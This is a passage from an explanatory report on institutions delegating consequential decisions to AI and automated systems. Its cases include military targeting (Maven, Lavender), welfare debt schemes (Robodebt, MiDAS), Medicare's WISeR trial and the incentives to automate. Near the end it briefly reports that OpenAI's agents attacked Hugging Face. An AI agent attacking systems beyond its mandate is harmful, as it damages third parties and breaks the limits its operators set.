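Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a second-hand summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military has added more public information, which might include a school's website, and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that the new checks have already caught some anomalies.

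Checks like these might have saved the school if they had existed in February, because the evidence was easy to find. They won't catch everything. A clinic that opened last month, for example, may have no website and not appear in any recent image. Maven also still cannot correct the main intelligence database by itself, so an error it flags may remain there for the next planner unless a person fixes the record.

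The changes also give staff more reason to rely on Maven and, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, less reason to check. Before the strike, some staff wrongly assumed that Maven checked for stale intelligence, which it now does. If Maven catches nine in ten bad records and staff respond by dropping a manual check that used to catch half, fewer errors will get through overall, but nobody will be looking for the ones Maven misses.

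### Lavender and the Gospel

The target in Minab was a building on an old list. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that a software system called Lavender had helped to write a list of people to target in Gaza. Their account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

The officers said that Lavender gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned which characteristics to look for from data on known members, and commanders set the threshold above which a person became a target. A lower threshold produces more targets and usually a higher share of mistakes. The officers said the system had marked about 37,000 people at its peak.

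They also said that the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and then approved its wide use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake. This is not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. In the early weeks of the war, some officers spent around 20 seconds checking a name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Keating repeats the magazine's description of the human role as a "rubber stamp".

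The Gospel, a related system, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The evidence for its speed is better because it comes from a named commander. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day. His figures don't show how many of the targets were sound.

The army rejected the account of Lavender. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that it meets international law and the army's own rules. The army has described the Gospel as a tool that makes recommendations to an analyst.

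The army mostly describes the procedure and the officers describe what they did, so both could be accurate if officers spent 20 seconds on a required check. But they contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant, and outsiders can't resolve this without access to the software or its records. Six officers who agree are better evidence than one, although they may have seen only part of the operation.

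### Weapons that choose their targets after launch

Some missiles, like the Tomahawks used at Minab, fly to fixed coordinates that people have already chosen. Other weapons select their own targets after someone has launched or activated them. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it.

Automated air defence is the older and more common case, and geometry explains why navies adopted it. A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon until late in its flight. With the ship's radar at a height of *h*₁ metres and the missile at *h*₂ metres, the radar can first see it at a distance in kilometres of about:

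4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) = 4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 km

The factor of 4.12 in the radar-horizon formula allows for the curve of the Earth and the slight bending of radar waves. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 28 km from the radar horizon in about 92 seconds, and one flying three times as fast takes about 31 seconds. A gun that can hit a missile only within the last 1.5 km has five seconds to stop the slower one and less than two to stop the faster one. If several missiles arrive together, a person can't approve each shot.

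Shipboard guns such as the American Phalanx can search, track and fire without further approval once the crew switches them to automatic. War on the Rocks calls such defences the closest precedent for AI in targeting, but notes that they operate only in a narrow range of conditions and that people set the parameters in advance. In this they resemble the protective relay on a power line. The guns react to speed and course, which engineers can test, and civilian objects rarely fly straight at a warship at 300 metres per second.

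The arrangement is riskier in crowded skies. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile system classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile aimed at radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the system's classification and fired, killing both airmen.

Drones in Ukraine have brought this kind of autonomy to the front line. A pilot steers an attack drone by radio while watching its camera feed, but the link often fails in the last few hundred metres because of jamming or because the drone drops behind a hill. Developers have therefore added a small computer that tracks the shape of a vehicle the pilot has marked on the screen and steers the drone the rest of the way. A person still chooses the target in this case, but delegation goes much further if the drone searches an area for anything that resembles a tank and attacks it. Diplomats have discussed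 weapons of this kind at the United Nations since 2014.

Drones still have trouble recognising targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. This is one company's account, but the company has a commercial interest in reporting better results. Militaries can also avoid jamming by controlling the drone through a long optical fibre that unwinds behind it. The fibre can snag and it limits range, but it lets a person steer until impact, so jamming is not by itself a conclusive reason to let the drone choose its target.

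The United States is preparing for more of these weapons. Keating reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026 to oversee drones and AI.

### The military case for delegation

Commanders most often defend the use of AI on grounds of speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said two weeks into the Iran war that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". A mobile launcher may stay in one place for ten minutes, so even a perfect decision is useless if it takes an hour. Supporters add that rival powers are automating too, and that a military that insists on human speed may lose to one that doesn't. Software also reduces the number of staff needed. Republic World reports that in exercises 20 soldiers with Maven did work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

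Speed helps most when there are targets worth hitting. According to unnamed sources cited by Axios, Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking US forces in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. His criticism applies to a planned campaign like the one against Iran, in which the attacker chose the date and could have spent another day on the target list, but not to a ship with five seconds to stop a missile.

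Commanders also want to keep their own people alive. A gun crew reveals its position when it fires, and return fire may land within minutes, so software that finds the next target quickly lets the crew shoot and leave sooner. A drone that can finish an attack alone lets its pilot stay farther from the front. An uncrewed vehicle can clear a minefield or carry ammunition along a road under fire without putting a crew at risk. For an officer responsible for 100 soldiers, this may be the most persuasive argument. It supports using remote and uncrewed machines more strongly than letting them pick targets, although once jamming cuts the link to the operator, a remote weapon may have to pick its own targets to keep fighting.

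Supporters also argue that a machine will make fewer errors than tired and frightened people, and there is historical evidence for this. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its computer system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but members of the overwhelmed crew reported that it was descending towards them. More recently, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet after misidentifying it as an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes how the officer on watch gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

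Results for current AI are less encouraging. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time. In a comparison that Bloomberg reported in 2024, soldiers recognised tanks 84 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, and software doesn't get tired during long operations. Shabibi found no evidence that early AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after the military introduced it. But the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the rise may have had other causes, such as a heavier bombing campaign.

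Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks a machine that copies the existing process will make the same errors faster. AI could help, in his view, if militaries asked for tools designed to prevent civilian harm, but he says they rarely ask for them.

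## Benefits, health care and other public services

A public agency can automate most of a decision about someone's benefits with ordinary software. The first step is data matching, in which a computer compares what a claimant reported with other records, such as those of the tax office. A rule or a risk score then turns the comparison into a finding. A rule might treat any gap above $500 as a debt, while a risk score estimates how likely a claim is to be wrong based on its resemblance to past cases. The computer sends the claimant a notice with the finding and a deadline, and the claimant can appeal. If no official looks at the case before the notice goes out, nobody at the agency considers it until the claimant appeals.

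### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the later public inquiry into the scheme. The computer compared the earnings people had reported with their tax records. Benefit amounts depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave only a total for a much longer period. The department estimated fortnightly earnings by income averaging, which means dividing the total by the number of fortnights and assuming that the person earned the same amount in each.

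Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work. To keep the sums simple, say the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. She lawfully receives 13 × A$600, or A$7,800. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages out at A$1,000 in every fortnight. On that income, her benefit would have been:

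600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200 a fortnight

The computer therefore calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

Suppose a man with the same earnings claimed during the 13 fortnights when he was working, and told the agency he had no income. He owes the full A$7,800, but averaging gives him A$1,000 a fortnight too, so he gets the same bill for A$5,200. The department can't use this method to tell the honest claimant from the dishonest one, because the yearly total doesn't show when either of them earned the money. It needed their payslips for that, and more computing power would not have helped.

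Peter Whiteford, a researcher who reported to the inquiry, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging works reasonably well for people with steady earnings, but they are less likely to need benefits for part of the year. He notes that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The department also left claimants to prove that the computer was wrong. Its letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen, and for some periods they gave no phone number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The letters told people to check the tax data and upload payslips and bank statements. The department hired short-term staff who lacked the expertise to handle the inquiries. Someone who could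 no longer find a payslip from a café job five years earlier had little evidence to contest the average.

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the inquiry, estimates that Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Two mothers told the inquiry that their sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

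Appeals did not stop the scheme. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department neither appealed his ruling nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other claimants could not easily learn of it. The department kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, when the scheme was also losing in the Federal Court. In 2020, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging.

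Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the Robodebt inquiry, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. She thought a general compensation scheme would be too complex and recommended higher welfare payments instead, according to SBS's *The Robodebt inquiry made this 'reluctant' call on victims' compensation*. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million to settle a second legal claim.

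### MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to determine that people had committed fraud, as well as to claim debts. The system compared benefit claims with employers' records and, much like Robodebt, could spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks. When it found a discrepancy, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system recorded fraud. The agency could then demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, and collect the total from wages and tax refunds.

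The state later reviewed these findings, and the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported the results in 2018. Of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong, as were 44 per cent of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part, for a total of about 44,000 false accusations. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure exactly how much they helped, but accusations were still unreliable when they were involved. The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015. Some of the accused had lost homes or gone bankrupt. The state later repaid about $21 million and agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

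In the Netherlands, officials formally made the decisions on childcare benefit. From 2013, the tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model discriminated by using whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

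The score could ruin parents only because of how the tax authority read the law. A parent who couldn't document a small part of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros, and for years the courts agreed with this reading. Investigators also pursued every client of some childminding agencies without using the model. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By 2025, about 70,000 parents had applied for redress and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The number of victims is not an error rate for the algorithm, because it also reflects the repayment rule and the investigations done without the model.

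None of these systems used a language model. Robodebt used arithmetic, MiDAS mainly applied rules, and the Dutch model produced a score. A language model would be better at some of the work because it can read a payslip or a claimant's letter explaining that her shifts stopped in March. But if an agency gives it only a yearly total and tells it to calculate the debt, it has no more information than Robodebt had, and may give the same wrong answer in more polite language.

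Newer systems could also make such errors harder to find. Anyone could show with simple arithmetic that averaging was wrong, and the same proof worked for every case. A language model might misread one claimant's payslips and read the next claimant's correctly, leaving lawyers no single rule to challenge. An AI agent could match the records, reach the finding, write the letter and assess the reply. If it misunderstood the payslips at the start, it might well do so again when the claimant objected.

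### WISeR

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, pays for most treatments without requiring doctors to get approval first. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), which adds checks for 13 services in six states. The services include spinal steroid injections and skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds. Doctors can either ask a private technology company for approval in advance, known as prior authorisation, or treat the patient and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The companies use AI to help with these reviews.

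Rising spending on skin substitutes gives Medicare good reason to want more checks. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites figures from the health-policy organisation KFF showing that average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. These products cost Medicare $10.3 billion that year. Other services in the trial, such as steroid injections, cost far less.

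The contractor that processes Medicare claims still formally pays or refuses them, but it acts on the technology company's decision, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal ruling by Congress's audit office. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (2026) reports GAO's conclusion that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies for certain claims. A licensed clinician at each company must review every refusal, according to *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, so the software may recommend a refusal but can't issue one alone.

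No good public measure exists of how often the clinicians disagree with the software. The closest is an analysis by the *Washington Post*, which reached AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine, through a lawsuit. In Texas, the company approved 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after human review. If both figures describe the same requests, people reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, which means that the review had a real effect but also that most of the initial refusals were wrong or premature. Private Medicare plans, which have used prior authorisation for years, approve 92 per cent of requests nationally.

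Refusals were more common elsewhere. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions", but adds that the letters don't establish whether patients lost care they needed.

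The notices also went wrong, as they had in Australia. The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. In late February, CMS found that Zyter, the company for Arizona, had not sent any decision letters. Zyter blamed technical problems after a rushed start. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Doctors there still complained of long waits in March. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road to get a spinal injection he had been getting every quarter for years.

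Critics object most to the companies receiving a share of the spending that Medicare avoids. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts that share at up to 25 per cent and reports that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". To counter this incentive, CMS pays a company nothing for a refusal that a doctor overturns by resubmitting the request or appealing, and the company must pay for reviewing each resubmission. EFF found in the released documents that a low quality score also reduces a company's payments, but by only 5 to 10 per cent.

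Suppose a company would earn $1 million from sound refusals and another $120,000 from unsound ones that nobody contests. After a 10 per cent penalty on the total, it would keep $1,008,000, which is $8,000 more than it would earn from sound refusals alone. CMS can also withhold all payment or end the contract, which is a stronger deterrent. Still, an unsound refusal is profitable only if the doctor or patient gives up, so companies have the most to gain from such refusals where appeals are weak.

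Early results suggest that WISeR has reduced treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a research letter in which Neprash and Barnett compared the change in the six states with the change in the rest of the country. Over the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to their earlier level, and the other services by 19.5 per cent. Neprash said the researchers can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Some of the fall may come from doctors who stopped requesting approval, and their patients won't appear in any count of refusals.

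The Senate voted narrowly in July against taking up a proposal to repeal WISeR. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it a month earlier, but that bill stalled. In November the trial was still running under a temporary spending law.

### Immigration and welfare triage

Canada's immigration department uses rules derived partly from machine learning to sort visitor visa applications. The system can approve a straightforward applicant's eligibility on its own, and that decision normally stands. An officer still checks security and criminal records, and only an officer can refuse an application. Applicants the system doesn't classify as straightforward get a fuller examination and probably wait longer.

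The UK's Home Office has a tool that recommends which immigration cases staff should pursue. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 show that officials had to write an explanation when they rejected a recommendation, but not when they accepted one. This gives busy officials a small reason to accept each recommendation. The Home Office says officials review every recommendation, but it has not said how often they accept them.

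The Home Office has also tested language models on asylum cases. In an evaluation it published in 2025, a tool that summarised interview transcripts saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case, but the department removed 9 per cent of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The caseworker formally decides whether to grant asylum, but if she relies on a summary that omits a threat against the applicant's brother, she may refuse the claim without knowing about the threat.

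In welfare, agencies mostly use scores to choose whom to investigate. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions expected to find fraud or error in 64 per cent of the housing benefit claims that its model flagged. The actual share was only a little over a third, according to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained in 2024. Council staff caught the model's mistakes and didn't cut off the other claimants, but more than 200,000 people went through an unnecessary investigation.

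Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, as *MIT Technology Review* and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports described in 2025. An early version wrongly flagged migrants too often, so the city adjusted it. In a live trial, the adjusted version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often instead, and the city abandoned the project.

### An AI minister and an AI-native government

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that an AI system named Diella would be the minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had started that year as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. The state's digital agency built it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models. Rama said that Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders and that this would rid them of corruption.

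Rama remains legally in charge, because the presidential decree made him responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of how people would oversee it. The announcement also included no record of tenders Diella had decided, so no one could tell how often its choices would stand. Using a computer to award contracts doesn't stop the officials who write the criteria from taking bribes. In December 2025, prosecutors put the director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest in an investigation into alleged tender-rigging.

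*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes the United Arab Emirates' ambition to become the world's first fully AI-native government by 2027, with Microsoft and the local company Core42 as partners. The 2027 target comes from the emirate of Abu Dhabi, whose digital strategy aims to automate all government processes. The target doesn't specify how much judgement the emirate will delegate, because government processes include both routine tasks, such as renewing a parking permit, and consequential decisions, such as refusing a residence permit. At federal level, the UAE said in 2025 that an AI system would join cabinet meetings as an advisory member from January 2026. Ministers would still make the decisions, and the number of automated processes won't show how often they follow the system's advice.

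### The case for automating public decisions

The best argument for giving AI more of this work is that delay is harmful. A careful decision that takes two years may do more damage than a hasty one. In *AI in Government*, an opinion essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write that 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits. They suggest that AI could do the first review of the documents. They also think it could help with routine work in the US immigration courts, which have a backlog of millions of cases.

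Human decisions also vary more than they should. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of US asylum rulings, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another. Software that applied the same standard to everyone would remove that variation. But Robodebt also applied its standard consistently, and the standard was unsound, so an agency would first have to know that its own was sound.

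Automation can save money too, especially where an agency is short of staff. If the Home Office's tool saved 23 minutes on each of 100,000 asylum cases, it would save about 38,000 hours, or roughly what 23 people work in a year. The saving would be smaller if caseworkers had to reread the transcripts to catch bad summaries.

Portugal has used automation to help claimants. Poor households were entitled to a discount on electricity, but they had to apply, and most didn't. In 2016, the government began matching tax and social security records with the electricity companies' customer lists and applying the discount automatically. The number of households receiving it rose from under 200,000 to more than 700,000. The system matched data and applied a fixed rule, much as Robodebt did. But a mistake usually meant that the state gave a small discount to a household that didn't qualify, and a household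 it missed could still apply.

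## What pushes institutions to delegate

Supporters of automation usually cite benefits such as shorter queues, lower costs and fewer errors. But an institution may also delegate a decision because a rival has done so, a superior ordered it, a vendor offered a low price, or nobody on its staff can do the work any more. These pressures differ in how they work and in what can resist them.

### Tempo

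Some deadlines are physical, as when a grid's frequency collapses within seconds. More often institutions set the deadlines themselves, and speeding up one step creates pressure to automate the next.

Army Cyber Command operates, defends and attacks computer networks for the US Army. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said an AI agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, according to Military Times reporter Ceder. If an officer could check such work ten times as fast as she could do it, checking six months of it, or about 125 working days, would take her 12.5 days. The agent would produce that much in two days, so checking all its output would take about six officers working full time. A command that could spare only two would have to slow the agent down or leave about two-thirds of its output unchecked.

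Eubank's figure is a commander's claim about one kind of work, but the officer would fall behind any agent that works more than ten times as fast as she does. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect the same problem across the economy, with AI systems doing so much complex work so quickly that people can't closely oversee it.

### Cost and missing staff

Some organisations have no expert for the machine to replace. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, quotes Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, on the small municipal utilities that manage the power supply of some military bases. One person there may handle all the IT and also have to defend the network against foreign governments. Because that person can't watch the network around the clock, a program that isolates suspicious computers without human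 approval may be an improvement, even if it sometimes isolates a healthy one.

In larger agencies, cheap automation makes human review look expensive. If a caseworker's decision costs $40 and a model's costs $1, adding a $10 human check to the model's decision still saves $29. But the check makes up 91 per cent of the cost of each decision, so a manager who must find further savings has little else to cut. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers pay payroll taxes and must follow labour rules for their staff, but face few equivalent costs for software.

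A government can also create the staff shortage itself. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) discusses the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. It argues that the promise of AI administration helped to discredit the expertise of career civil servants and made a political transfer of power look like a technical change. This is critics' interpretation of the motive. Whatever the motive, an agency that cuts its staff before the software works will have few people left to notice the software's failures.

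### Orders from above

The clearest orders come from the US Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which requires the whole department to become "AI-first". The strategy sets up seven leading projects with monthly progress reports. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Every service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three more projects.

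Another of the seven, GenAI.mil, gives commercial language models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and later added Grok and a version of ChatGPT, according to Savage Minds, a commentary site.

The strategy gives officers and their commanders more to gain from relying on AI models, although it contains no instruction to let a model choose a target. Officials are to measure how much staff use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and to base future funding mainly on those figures. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Vendors' newest models should reach users within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test them. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the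 areas where obstacles should be removed.

Suppose one unit spends two days checking an AI-generated plan and another accepts a similar plan in ten minutes. The second unit has the better cycle time. Measures of mission impact could eventually reveal its bad plans, but they take longer to collect than a count of log-ins. Hegseth told the team responsible for the metrics that "speed dominates", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Annett and Giordano conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (National Defense University) that the push for AI is changing who holds decision-making authority.

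Orders also create organisations with a stake in delegation. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the command needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027. Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the services are creating specialist careers in autonomy and that each will set up its own component of the command.

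The Pentagon asked Congress for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 financial year, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). The group had previously received about $226 million, so the request is roughly 240 times as large. Congress could refuse, and some of the money could go to drones that a pilot steers throughout, which involve little delegation. But if the plan goes ahead, thousands of officers' careers will depend on autonomous weapons, and a later defence secretary will find it harder to change course.

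US civilian agencies have milder instructions. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told them to remove barriers to AI and required the larger ones to publish a strategy for adopting it. The memorandum also requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them and to stop using any that do not meet its minimum safeguards, although officials can grant waivers.

### Rivalry as a game

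Hegseth justifies the hurry by describing military AI as a race. According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Whether he is right depends on how large the two risks are, as a simple game illustrates.

Two rival states each choose whether to verify their AI systems' decisions or delegate them. Verification is slower, so a state gains an advantage if it delegates while its rival verifies. Each state that delegates also has an expected loss from accidents, *c*. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's. The values are illustrative.

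| | B verifies | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A verifies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 − *c* |
| **A delegates** | 4 − *c*, 1 | 2.5 − *c*, 2.5 − *c* |

If B verifies, A does better by delegating when *c* is below 1, because 4 − *c* is then more than 3. If B delegates, A does better by delegating when *c* is below 1.5, because 2.5 − *c* is then more than 1.

With *c* at 0.5, each state therefore delegates whatever the other does. Each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had verified. Neither can fix this alone, because a state that returns to verification while its rival delegates drops to 1. This is what people mean when they say that competition makes delegation unavoidable.

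With *c* between 1 and 1.5, either outcome is stable. Two states that verify will continue to do so, and two that delegate will too, even though at *c* = 1.25 they get only 1.25 each. What A should do depends on the probability, *p*, that B verifies. A's expected payoff is 1 + 2*p* from verifying and 2.5 − *c* + 1.5*p* from delegating, so verification is better when:

*p* > 3 − 2*c*

At *c* = 1.25, A should verify if it thinks B is more likely than not to verify too. When *c* is above 1.5, accidents do enough harm that verifying is better whatever the rival does.

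Shared rules can change the states' incentives. If *c* is 0.5 and a treaty adds a penalty of 0.6 for delegating, the total becomes 1.1. Mutual verification is then stable, provided each side is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will comply. With a penalty above 1, each state would verify even if it didn't trust the other. Repetition also helps if either state would respond to a breach by delegating for ever. At *c* = 0.5, a state that cheats gains 0.5 once and loses 1 in every later round, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the states care at least a third as much about each round as about the one before.

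All of this requires each side to find out what the other is doing. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can add or remove that requirement overnight. This is a serious problem for arms control and one reason to involve technical experts, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) urges.

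Accidents restrain a state only if they harm it and its leaders know about them. The children who died in Minab were Iranian, so their deaths may add little to *c* as the US government calculates it. The false report about a Chinese ship might have raised its estimate of *c*, but the public heard of the report only months later, from unnamed officials.

Khlaaf and Myers West think that talk of an arms race leads officials to underestimate the danger. They warn that unreliable models could cause strategic mistakes and give adversaries new weaknesses to exploit, which amounts to a high *c*. They also doubt that military AI has brought the advantage its supporters claim. If a state gains nothing by delegating alone, the 4 in the table becomes a 3, and two states that verify have no reason to stop verifying when *c* is positive. US engineers set explicit safety limits during an earlier arms race.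 Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people.

The strategy gives no estimate of *c*, so its claim that the risk of slowness is greater is unsupported. The game also fits armies and competing power generators much better than public agencies. Australia's welfare office, for example, has no rival that would take over its claimants if it checked their debts.

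### Suppliers' selling

OpenAI began a series of meetings with American power companies on 20 July, according to the Politico report *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026). That month, it hosted security chiefs from a dozen large utilities in San Francisco. It later met companies that together serve more than half of the US population to discuss Daybreak, its $1 billion cybersecurity programme. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a Daybreak partnership to executives from Duke Energy, Exelon and other companies at an industry meeting in Colorado.

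Altman was offering protection against autonomous hacking a few weeks after the disclosure that OpenAI's own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The threat may still be real, and a utility might reasonably want help from the people who understand it best. Finding flaws in software also doesn't involve deciding who loses power. But attacks by AI agents move quickly, so a utility might eventually let a defensive system disconnect a control computer by itself, which in a substation is close to an operating decision.

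Utilities can't buy AI services as freely as banks can, because regulators limit the costs they may recover from customers, as OpenAI's head of global energy policy, John McCarrick, acknowledged to Politico. A very low price avoids this problem. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched that price, and Google charged 47 cents. At $1, an agency has little reason to ask whether it needs the tool, and its staff may rely on it by the time the price rises.

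Some suppliers also help define what their customers need. Vincent reports that Hegseth has started Project Meridian to work out which technologies the US military will need in future wars. Its co-directors are Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, whose Grok model is on GenAI.mil, Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril, and the former politician Newt Gingrich. Musk and Luckey know the technology well, but their companies will profit if the project recommends more of it. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and the public's representatives should decide how much of it to accept.

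### Loss of skills

An institution can take a decision back from an AI only while somebody there still knows how to make it. Medicine has some of the best direct evidence that this skill can fade. In 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced the AI and in 22.4 per cent of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

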